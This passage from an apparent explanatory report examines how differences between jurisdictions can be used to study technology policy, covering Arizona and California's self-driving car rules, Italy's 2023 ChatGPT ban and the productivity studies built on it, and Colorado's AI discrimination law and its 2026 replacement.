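| 100 cars move to Arizona | +100 | −100 | 200 | 0 |
| Companies add 200 cars in Arizona | +200 | 0 | 200 | +200 |
| Companies retire 200 cars in California | 0 | −200 | 200 | −200 |

In general, if *m* cars move, companies add *n* new ones in Arizona and retire *c* in California, the two changes are:

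change in gap = 2*m* + *n* + *c*

change in total = *n* − *c*

A researcher can't tell from the gap alone which of these things happened. Knowing the total as well helps, but separating all three requires records of where each company's cars were before and after. The right figure also depends on the user's goal. A governor of Arizona who wants local jobs cares about the cars that arrived (*m* + *n*), whether or not they came from California, while a federal official who wants the technology to develop faster cares about the total.

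The actual gap in March 2018 was about 235 cars, and Uber's 16 cars could account for at most 32 of that. Companies may have sent many more cars to Arizona that they would otherwise have tested in California, but nobody can identify those cars from the counts. Some of Uber's testing had also returned to California by then, as the company was operating in both San Francisco and Arizona.

Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, nearly halved its testing miles in California between 2016 and 2017. Insurance Journal suggests that the reporting rules may have pushed companies to test elsewhere. But Waymo was also preparing to open a robotaxi service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, and needed to test where it planned to operate.

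The counts are also unreliable. Arizona did not register test cars separately from other cars, so its figure came from the governor's office, which had an interest in a high number. A car that sits in a depot counts as much as one that drives all day. Without matching counts from before 2015, a researcher can compare only the levels in 2018, not the changes that led to them.

### Weather, roads and engineers

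Arizona's dry, sunny weather also attracted companies, because snow can interfere with a car's sensors. The weather helps explain why they preferred Phoenix to Pittsburgh, but it explains less about why they preferred Arizona to California, much of which is also sunny and dry.

Road layout probably matters more for this pair. Phoenix's suburbs have wide, straight streets on a grid, while San Francisco has steep hills, dense traffic and many pedestrians. A company that wanted to launch a service quickly might well choose Phoenix even if both states had the same rules. Roads also affect crash rates, so they confound comparisons of safety as well as activity.

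Chandler had a technology industry before Waymo arrived. Insurance Journal reports that a quarter of the city's workforce had high-tech jobs and that Intel employed 10,000 people in the area. Chandler's economic development director said many local companies already worked in the supply chain for autonomous vehicles.

The location of the engineers biases the estimate downward. Waymo and many of its rivals had their engineers in California, and it is convenient to test a car near the people who fix it. With identical rules, California might have had far more test cars than Arizona, in which case a gap of 235 understates the effect of the rules. Nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the upward bias from roads and weather.

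The importance of these advantages probably also changed over time. California suited early prototypes, which needed frequent attention from engineers, but Arizona's simple roads became more valuable once companies wanted to carry passengers. Testing could therefore have shifted towards Phoenix around 2017 even if both states had had the same rules, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

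### Why crash reports did not settle the safety question

California also had a public record of every minor crash, while a similar crash in Arizona might leave none.

Suppose crashes rise from 20 to 40 in both states, but one state records all of them and the other only a quarter. The official figures would rise from 20 to 40 in the first state and from 5 to 10 in the second. Difference-in-differences would show 15 extra crashes in the first state, although the true difference is zero. Comparing percentage changes would solve the problem here, since both figures doubled, but only if the second state continued to miss the same share of crashes.

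California's reporting requirement was part of the same rules that might have made testing safer, so there was no comparable safety data from before the rules. Disengagements, when the driver takes over from the software, are an even worse measure. A cautious company reports more of them because it tells its drivers to take over early, while a company that tests on easy roads reports fewer.

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, ordered companies across the country to report crashes involving automated driving systems. This removed the most basic problem in comparing the two states, because a crash in Phoenix now had to meet the same definition as one in San Francisco. Companies in California still had to report separately to state agencies. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy* (Buckley, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers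 these state requirements alongside the federal order.

But the order doesn't require companies to report the total miles their cars drive, so the reports alone can't be used to calculate a crash rate. They also can't fill in what went unrecorded in Arizona before 2021, which includes the whole period when the two states' testing rules differed most.

Even with better data, differences in roads complicate the comparison. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) describes a study in which robotaxis' safety advantage over human drivers was largest in Phoenix. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers in the same city removes some of the effect of local roads. But the advantage could be largest in Phoenix because its wide streets suit robotaxis particularly well or because its human drivers crash more often, neither of which would result from Arizona's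 permissive rules.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, near Phoenix. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. DeArman reports that the car was travelling at 38 mph and that its safety driver had apparently been watching a television show. The sensors detected Herzberg, but Uber's preliminary investigation found that the software classified her as not needing an immediate response. Uber had tuned it too far towards ignoring harmless objects, such as plastic bags. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

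Uber halted its tests everywhere, and eight days after the crash Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, but other companies could continue. An order he had signed on 1 March, less than three weeks before the crash, opened the way to commercial robotaxis and remained in force. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of that order into state law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The governor could therefore no longer change those provisions by executive order.

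A single death is very weak evidence about which state had the safer rules. If every test car in the two states had been equally dangerous, the first death would still have had a 62% chance of happening in Arizona, because 600 of the 965 cars were there.

The federal investigation is more informative because it traced the causes of this crash. The Regulatory Review's *State Regulation Fosters Autonomous Vehicle Development* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board considered Arizona's relaxed permitting a contributing factor. But Uber was also testing in San Francisco at the time, under California rules that evidently did not stop it from using a seriously flawed system, so it is far from clear that a California permit would have saved Herzberg.

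### From test cars to paying passengers

California opened its roads to cars with no human driver only a month after Arizona's new order. The DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment on 2 April 2018, according to a California State Assembly briefing. The larger delay came from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates companies that carry passengers for money. In November 2020 it created a permit to charge for driverless rides, and in June 2022 it issued the first one to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Waymo had opened its driverless service to the public around Phoenix in October 2020.

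Phoenix's lead was therefore about 20 months. Part of it must be due to California's extra permit, but San Francisco's streets would have taken longer to master under any rules.

In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its federal crash reports, which shows that even a reporting rule that applies in both states depends on companies describing their crashes honestly.

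Two days after California suspended Cruise, the company stopped running its driverless cars across the country, including in Phoenix, although Arizona had not ordered it to. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so both states lost the service.

### What remained in late 2026

The early difference between the two states' written rules has grown. On 28 April 2026 California's DMV adopted rules described in the Assembly's briefing as the most significant update since 2018. A company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer a service (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Each stage requires 50,000 miles for cars. Local officials can also keep driverless cars out of certain areas during emergencies (ABC7 News, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*).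 Arizona's 2021 law is still largely based on the order of March 2018.

The new rules also let California police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Arizona's 2018 order already allowed police to cite the company operating the car.

For passengers, the two states have become much more alike. Both have commercial robotaxis, and *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo began offering freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix at the same time, in November 2025. Expansion within California can still be slow. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) notes that the DMV approved a larger service area, including San Diego and Sacramento, on 21 November 2025. The California Public Utilities Commission gave its approval almost nine months later, on 14 August 2026, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The commission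 did not cause all of that delay, since the safety plan it had to review was dated January 2026.

The old difference is clearest for trucks. California excluded autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds until April 2026, while Buckley and colleagues report that automated freight operations were already under way in Arizona. The gap will not close at once, because California now requires up to 500,000 miles of testing, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. A company with ten trucks that each cover 100,000 miles a year would need six months to drive that far. Fredly reports that the requirement applies to both stages.

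Rules in one state now affect service in the other. In spring 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways after its cars entered construction zones. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) counts 13 reported incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July, with Californian cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

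The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, south of San Francisco (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

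Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, suggest using differences between states to study the effects of AI policy, and note that firms can settle where the rules suit them and then press other states to change theirs. Uber's move fits the first part of that description. With the freeway ban, by contrast, the strict state influenced the permissive one. Someone comparing freeway crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars in the two states in late November 2026 would find none in either, and might wrongly conclude that the ban had made no difference. Companies spread the rules' effects across the border in this pair, whereas users could evade Italy's ChatGPT ban themselves.

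### The arguments for each approach

The argument for permissive rules is mainly about speed. Driverless systems improve with experience on real roads, and if they become safer than human drivers, every delay means more deaths. Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer serious crashes. Phoenix also got a public driverless service well before San Francisco.

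Waymo's record is good evidence for allowing its current cars, but much weaker evidence for having allowed all companies to test in 2016. The same permissive rules also allowed Uber to test a much less safe system. Nor does testing more cars quickly establish which companies are safe. The Regulatory Review cites an estimate by the research organisation RAND that proving driverless cars are as safe as human drivers through road tests alone would take more than 500 years at the testing rates of the time.

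Supporters of permits can point out that California's requirements did not drive the industry away. The Regulatory Review counts more than 50 companies with testing permits there, though a permit doesn't show how much a company tests. It also finds that the companies' incident reports contained almost no information relevant to safety. This weakens the case for California's original system, which required a lot of paperwork.

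The best evidence for permits comes from how the DMV later used them. Arizona was able to stop Uber without a permit system, but Ducey suspended the company only after someone had died. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving after an incident on Route 101 that, according to the company, involved no injuries or collisions. It could ban only freeway driving and require proof that the cars could handle construction zones before lifting the ban. Nobody can know whether this prevented a death, but it was a more precise measure than Arizona's 2018 suspension. Waymo applied the restriction everywhere, so people in Phoenix got whatever protection it offered without Arizona having to issue a permit.

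## Italy's four-week ChatGPT ban and its neighbours

People in Italy lost access to ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023, while people in neighbouring countries kept it. Several groups of researchers have used these four weeks to estimate what the chatbot was worth to programmers and companies. They disagree even about whether losing it made beginners more or less productive.

### The order and its appeal to researchers

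On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release, a fault let some users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the chatbot's maker, OpenAI, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires a legal basis for processing personal data, and the Garante argued that OpenAI had none for collecting it in bulk to train its models. OpenAI had 20 days to report how it was complying and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales. It responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses.

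OpenAI reopened the service after adding an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to their data being used for training. The company offered new rights to people across Europe, so Italy's neighbours got part of the benefit without issuing an order.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why the order appealed to researchers. The Garante gave no public warning, so companies and programmers could not prepare. It also acted over privacy rather than Italian productivity, which weakens Mill's objection that whatever led to a policy may also affect the outcome. The order was not a complete surprise, because the Garante had issued a similar one against Replika, a companion chatbot, in February.

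Because the order was sudden, it is less likely to have reflected trends in Italy's economy. Other differences between countries remain, and in April 2023 these included Easter and several national holidays.

### Three studies of programmers

Three of the studies use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it keeps a public, time-stamped record of their activity.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. This figure covers only one measure, whether a user published a release (a version of a program that others can download), and only users who listed an employer or other organisation. On an average day 2.4% of these users published a release, and the ban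 lowered that share by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The sample included about 960 such users in Italy, so the fall amounts to roughly 23 missing releases over the two days. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%.

The main analysis covered four measures of activity, two groups of users and two periods, giving 16 estimates. This estimate for releases was the only statistically significant one, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests. In its favour, releases were Kreitmeir and Raschky's preferred measure.

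Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared the four working days before the order with the four after it. Overall output did not change significantly. But less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, produced output on 25.3% of days, compared with an expected 23.4%, a rise of 8%. They also had more of their proposed code changes accepted. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, which they found hard to spot.

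Among experienced users, the chance of closing an issue (a bug report or other task) on a given day fell by almost 40%, from a base of 2%. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as lower productivity on routine tasks. However, closures of issues that projects had labelled as easy showed no clear change.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and counted new projects, saved code changes ("commits") and proposals to change a project's code. Activity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the rest.

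| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8,193 | 36,358 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time under the ban | 2 working days | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure | Any release that day | Any output that day | Number of actions that week |
| Main result | −50%, users with an organisation | +8%, less experienced users | −6.4%, all users |

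### Why the answers differ

Bonabi and colleagues think the 2024 study covered too short a period, since software projects take weeks. But when they limited their own analysis to the first week of the ban, they found an even larger fall of 8.7%, so the two studies have conflicting results for almost the same days.

The choice of measure probably explains more. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every action, about 90% of which were commits. Someone who works on more days but saves fewer changes each day would raise the first measure but could lower the second. The count also depends heavily on a few prolific users. Kreitmeir and Raschky still found a rise among beginners when they used counts, but they took logarithms of those counts, which gives prolific users less weight.

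The studies also define beginners differently. An account opened in 2017 was six years old by the time of the ban, so the 2024 study's less experienced half includes many people whom Bonabi and colleagues would call intermediate.

Easter may account for much of the rise among less experienced Italians. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated their analysis for the week before Good Friday in 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist. They found a rise of 1.6 percentage points in this group, compared with 1.9 points in 2023. The 2022 estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and they considered it reassuring. But it is four-fifths the size of the 2023 estimate, so it does little to rule out an Easter effect.

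They measured quality by the share of a user's proposed changes that project owners accepted. Beginners averaged 2.6%, almost the same as the share of days on which they had any change accepted (2.7%), so days without a proposal seem to count as zero. The measure would then rise whenever more people had a change accepted, even if owners accepted the same share of proposals as before. This result holds up best after the study's correction for testing many outcomes, but it may be weak evidence about quality.

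Holidays also complicate the results of Bonabi and colleagues. Italian activity was clearly lower in only two of the four weeks of the ban, the first and the last. The last week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France, where about four-fifths of the comparison users were. The study adjusted for the number of working days, but 25 April fell on a Tuesday, and many Italians also take the Monday off in such weeks. The first week is better evidence because the 2022 figures suggest that Italians are, if anything, relatively active just before Easter.

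The estimated fall also depends on which weeks before the ban are used as the baseline. Relative to the comparison group, Italian activity was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the study than in the last week before the ban. These early differences were not statistically significant, but they raise the baseline. A rough calculation from the weekly figures suggests that using only the four weeks before the ban would shrink the estimated fall from 6.4% to about 4%.

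The claim that ChatGPT increased knowledge sharing by 9.6% is much weaker. Knowledge sharing, which Bonabi and colleagues measured by code reviews, discussions and issue reports, did not fall significantly during the ban. The 9.6% rise is the difference between the weeks before the ban and the weeks after access returned. Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so the rise can't show the effect of access unless losing the tool and getting it back changed people's habits. The only week with a clear rise was 13–19 May, which included Ascension Day, a public holiday in France but not in Italy or Portugal.

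Other researchers have used the same four weeks to study other outcomes. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025), for example, examines how many reviews consumers wrote. The more outcomes researchers test against a single event, the more likely some are to show an effect by chance, and a statistical correction within one paper can't account for tests in the others.

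### The effect of the order and the effect of losing access

Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT during the ban. The easiest way was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used a synthetic control built from other EU countries to estimate how much the ban increased interest in such tools. On 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a scale from 0 to 100. The increase faded over the next three days, perhaps because people had found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, which hide a user's location and are hard to block, rose by about 9% over the week.

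Bonabi and colleagues assumed that few people had started using VPNs in the first week, so they took the similar result for that week as evidence that bypassing the ban did not matter much. The surge in searches on 3 April makes that assumption doubtful.

Some users could also turn to GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types and remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found that activity fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. They considered these results similar, and the gap could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with some programmers having switched to Copilot.

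The studies therefore estimate the effect of the *order* on everyone in Italy, including people who never used ChatGPT and people who bypassed the block. The effect of *losing access* applies only to users who actually lost it. If the order affected nobody else, the two are related like this:

effect of the order = share of people who lost access × average effect on those people

Suppose the order reduced activity by 6.4%. If 80% of programmers lost access, their activity fell by 8% on average, but if only 20% did, it fell by 32%. None of these studies had data on who used ChatGPT or who bypassed the block, so their results can't distinguish between these figures.

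The formula also fails if the order affected people who kept their access. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that output fell because programmers spent time looking for a way around the block. That lost time would be an effect of the order, but it wouldn't show that ChatGPT had made anyone more productive. A regulator considering a ban needs to know the effect of the order, given that some people will get around it, while an employer deciding whether to buy a chatbot needs to know the effect of access.

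Even a perfect estimate of either would be a poor guide to the effects of a permanent ban. People widely expected ChatGPT to return, so they had little reason to learn new methods, and companies had little reason to move. Under a ban lasting several years, they might adapt and lose less than in the first week, or fall further behind as the tools improved elsewhere. At best, the studies measure how much programmers depended in the short run on a four-month-old chatbot. They also cover only public projects. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, so their employees may have lost access more completely than people working on open-source code at home.

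### What happened to share prices

Share prices reflect investors' expectations about future profits, so they might be a better guide to long-term effects. Bertomeu and colleagues matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. They treated information and professional services as the industries most exposed to generative AI. During the ban, the share prices of exposed Italian companies fell about 9% relative to those of less exposed Italian companies, after adjusting for the same difference among the matched companies.

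Little of the 9% can come from losing ChatGPT for a month. If a company is worth 15 years of profits, a month with no profit at all would reduce its value by only about 0.6%. Investors may instead have taken the order as a sign that Italy would regulate AI more strictly for years to come. That would fit with exposed companies not noticeably recovering in the two months after access returned.

Something unrelated to ChatGPT could also have caused the gap. More than half of it came from the comparison group, where exposed companies did 4.7 points better than others, while in Italy they did about 4 points worse. Attributing the whole 9% to the order assumes that exposed Italian companies would otherwise have made gains like those elsewhere.

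The Italian stock market as a whole did not react significantly, but WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), a university press release about the study, had a headline about how the ban had hurt businesses and the economy.

The study's evidence from financial analysts is more convincing. It compares analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company should have affected both groups. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the decline was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-written text. This pattern is easier to attribute to lost access than a fall in share prices is, because the analysts whose output fell most were probably the heaviest ChatGPT users.

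### What became of the case against OpenAI

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT became available again in Italy. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, the first under the GDPR for generative AI according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform users. It also ordered OpenAI to run a media campaign about how the company trains its models.

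Neither penalty lasted. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court ruled Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without clearing the company of the violations. Austria's platform law had failed for a similar reason, a dispute over which EU country may regulate a foreign service.

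The Garante has used emergency orders against other AI services since 2023. In January 2025 it ordered the Chinese companies behind the chatbot DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after they told it that European law did not apply to them. That order was as abrupt as the one against ChatGPT, but it is much less useful to researchers because Italians could by then switch to several similar chatbots. A comparison with France or Spain would mostly show the effect of losing one brand.

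## Colorado's AI discrimination law and the states that rejected similar bills

Italy's order against ChatGPT took effect before anyone could prepare for it, but Colorado gave more than 20 months' notice of its law on discrimination by AI systems, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. The legislature then delayed the law, and in May 2026 replaced it before any company had to comply. Virginia and Connecticut had meanwhile stopped similar bills. Because the law's duties never applied in any of the three states, the comparison between the state that passed the law and the two that didn't is weaker than it looks.

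### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, *consequential decisions* about a person's education, job, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required the developers of such systems and the organisations that used them (*deployers*) to take reasonable care to protect people from *algorithmic discrimination*. This meant unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Software can have such an impact without using any of these characteristics. For example, a program that marks down gaps in employment may reject more women.

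If a Denver company had bought software that ranks job applicants, the developer would have had to explain what kind of data it used to train the software, how it tested for discrimination and what the known limits were. The company would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the software's impact every year and tell applicants about the software before it affected a decision. A rejected applicant could have asked the company to fix incorrect data and appealed the decision, to a human reviewer if technically feasible. If the company discovered that the software had discriminated, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the act.

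Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk programme and the assessment if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

### How close the decisions were

The table shows the final votes on each bill, taken from the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2094* (2025) and a report by the Connecticut news site CT Mirror (2025).

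| Bill | Senate | House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | 28–7 | 41–22 | Signed |
| Connecticut, 2024 | Passed on party lines | No vote | Died |
| Virginia, 2025 | 21–19 | 52–46 | Vetoed |
| Connecticut, 2025 | 32–4 | No vote | Died |

Virginia's 21–19 Senate vote didn't decide the outcome, so it lacks what made the near-tie in the Austrian referendum useful. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill on 24 March 2025, so Virginia would have had no law whichever way the Senate voted. IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* notes that overriding the veto required two-thirds of both chambers. In the Senate that meant 27 of 40 members, six more than had supported the bill.

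The veto was far from random. The Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025) argues that the bill would burden small firms and that existing laws already cover discrimination. It also describes the administration's other efforts to attract companies and help start-ups, which would confound any comparison of business growth in Virginia and Colorado. Chance probably played a larger part in Youngkin's 2021 election, which he won by about two percentage points, but a different governor would have changed many other policies too.

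A Democratic governor might not have signed the bill either. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed the bills passed by his own party's senators. Connecticut Public (2024) explained that the House speaker could spare Lamont from openly threatening a veto by not calling a vote. The following year the sponsor, Senator James Maroney, removed the provisions on algorithmic discrimination shortly before the Senate voted. He told Pluribus News that a strong bipartisan vote mattered most. Lamont still threatened a veto, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Maroney Responds to Senate Rejection of Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025), and the House again did not vote. Nobody knows how close a House vote would have been in either year.

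The rejected bills also differed from Colorado's. Connecticut's 2025 bill no longer dealt with algorithmic discrimination by the time it passed the Senate. Virginia's had fewer requirements than Colorado's act, and the privacy group EPIC opposed it because of its loopholes (*Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation*, 2025). Comparing states only by whether they have "the law" would hide these differences.

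### From delay to replacement

Polis signed the 2024 act but urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. In 2025 they postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed he would not enforce the original act that summer.

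Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court order, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The lawsuit may have influenced the terms of the replacement, but Colorado would probably have changed the old act or delayed it again anyway. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* notes that legislators had been working on a revision since 2024. The legislative session was also about to end, and the old act was due to take effect seven weeks later.

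### What survived

The new act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The table compares its main duties with those of the 2024 act.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Deployers | Removed |
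| Public statement about systems and their risks | Developers and deployers | Removed |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Uses, limits, training data and tests for discrimination | Uses, limits and training data |
| Notice before a decision | Normally sent to each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
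| Explanation of an adverse decision | Main reasons, AI's role, and data used | AI's role, within 30 days, and data used on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

The new act also no longer covers decisions about legal services. The old act applied if an AI system's output was capable of altering a decision, while the new one requires the output to affect the decision, for example by scoring or ranking people. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but this provision expires in 2030.

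One duty, human review, became stricter. The 2024 act did not define the term, but the new act requires a trained reviewer who can overturn the decision, considers the underlying evidence and does not simply defer to the software.

The new act generally kept individuals' rights in some form but dropped the duties to look for discrimination across many people. Suppose hiring software rejects 60% of men and 75% of equally qualified women. Under the new act, a rejected woman can learn what role the software played and ask a person to reconsider, but she can't see the two rejection rates. The old act would have required the company to look for the risk of such a gap in a yearly assessment. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, and the new act makes clear that both developers and deployers can be liable, but someone has to discover the discrimination before anyone can be held liable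 for it.

### Retreat or refinement

Lawyers and legal publishers disagree about how to describe the change. Scace calls the new law scaled back, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) emphasises the law's focus on transparency. By contrast, PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) says the revision moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

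Some evidence supports the refinement reading. Senator Robert Rodriguez, the lead Senate sponsor of the 2024 act, also sponsored its replacement, and several of the original supporters backed it. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) considers the new act narrower but still significant for companies that use these systems. The act applies to organisations of any size, including non-profits.

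But the claim about outcomes seems only half right. An adverse outcome now triggers most of a person's rights, yet the act no longer requires companies to take care to prevent discriminatory outcomes. Preventing them was the aim that made the 2024 act distinctive, and the change is better described as a retreat from it.

### What a law can do before it applies

A study that treats Colorado as having had an AI discrimination law since May 2024 cannot estimate the effect of complying with it, because nobody had to comply. It could at most detect anticipation effects, such as companies testing their hiring software early or giving it up. Finding no change would not show that the duties would have been useless or harmless, since companies may have been waiting until they had to comply.

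Waiting was often reasonable. For example, a company might be able to prepare now for $100,000, or wait and pay $150,000 for a rushed job if the law takes effect. Preparing early is then cheaper on average only if the law has more than a two-thirds chance of taking effect. Polis's call for revisions, the delay and the lawsuit each gave companies a reason to lower their estimate of that chance.

There is little direct evidence that companies changed their software because of the act. Law firms advised clients to prepare, but that doesn't show how many did. Large employers may also have had other reasons to test their systems, such as European rules or existing discrimination law. The clearest early reactions were political and legal. xAI sued over duties that had not yet taken effect, and business groups and legislators argued about them for two years.

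The evidence that Colorado influenced other states is somewhat better. CT Mirror counted eight states attempting comprehensive AI regulation in 2025, some with bills modelled on Colorado's. However, a similar bill did not necessarily follow Colorado's, since Connecticut's Senate had passed its 2024 bill by 25 April, more than a week before Colorado's Senate passed SB 24-205. Connecticut also gave up its discrimination provisions a year before Colorado did, so each state may have influenced the other, or both may have responded to the same opposition from business.

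Connecticut, which had twice rejected AI regulation, has since passed an AI law. Lamont and Maroney reached a deal in 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. The bill passed 131–17 in the House and 32–4 in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Connecticut Passes Bipartisan AI Regulation Bill* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that some duties began on 1 October 2026, including one for employers to disclose in certain layoff notices whether AI was involved. Colorado's duties were due to start three months later.

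### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate rejected a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that criticised Colorado's act by name and set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The administration was still objecting to the act after Colorado had replaced it. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a federal proposal of July 2026 that mentions the act.

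Federal support does not guarantee that a challenge will succeed. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September, the court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that xAI has appealed.

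This pressure complicates comparisons between states, because a federal lawsuit is a greater threat to states with AI laws than to those without them. The executive order can't explain the decisions in Virginia and Connecticut in the first half of 2025, because it came later. It may have contributed to Colorado's retreat, although Colorado's legislators wanted changes before the order was issued.

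### Rules and enforcement in late 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has had to comply with either version of Colorado's act. The new version requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, the day its duties begin. His office published draft rules on 11 August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). According to Byte Back (2026), the draft explains when AI "materially influences" a decision and what counts as meaningful human review.

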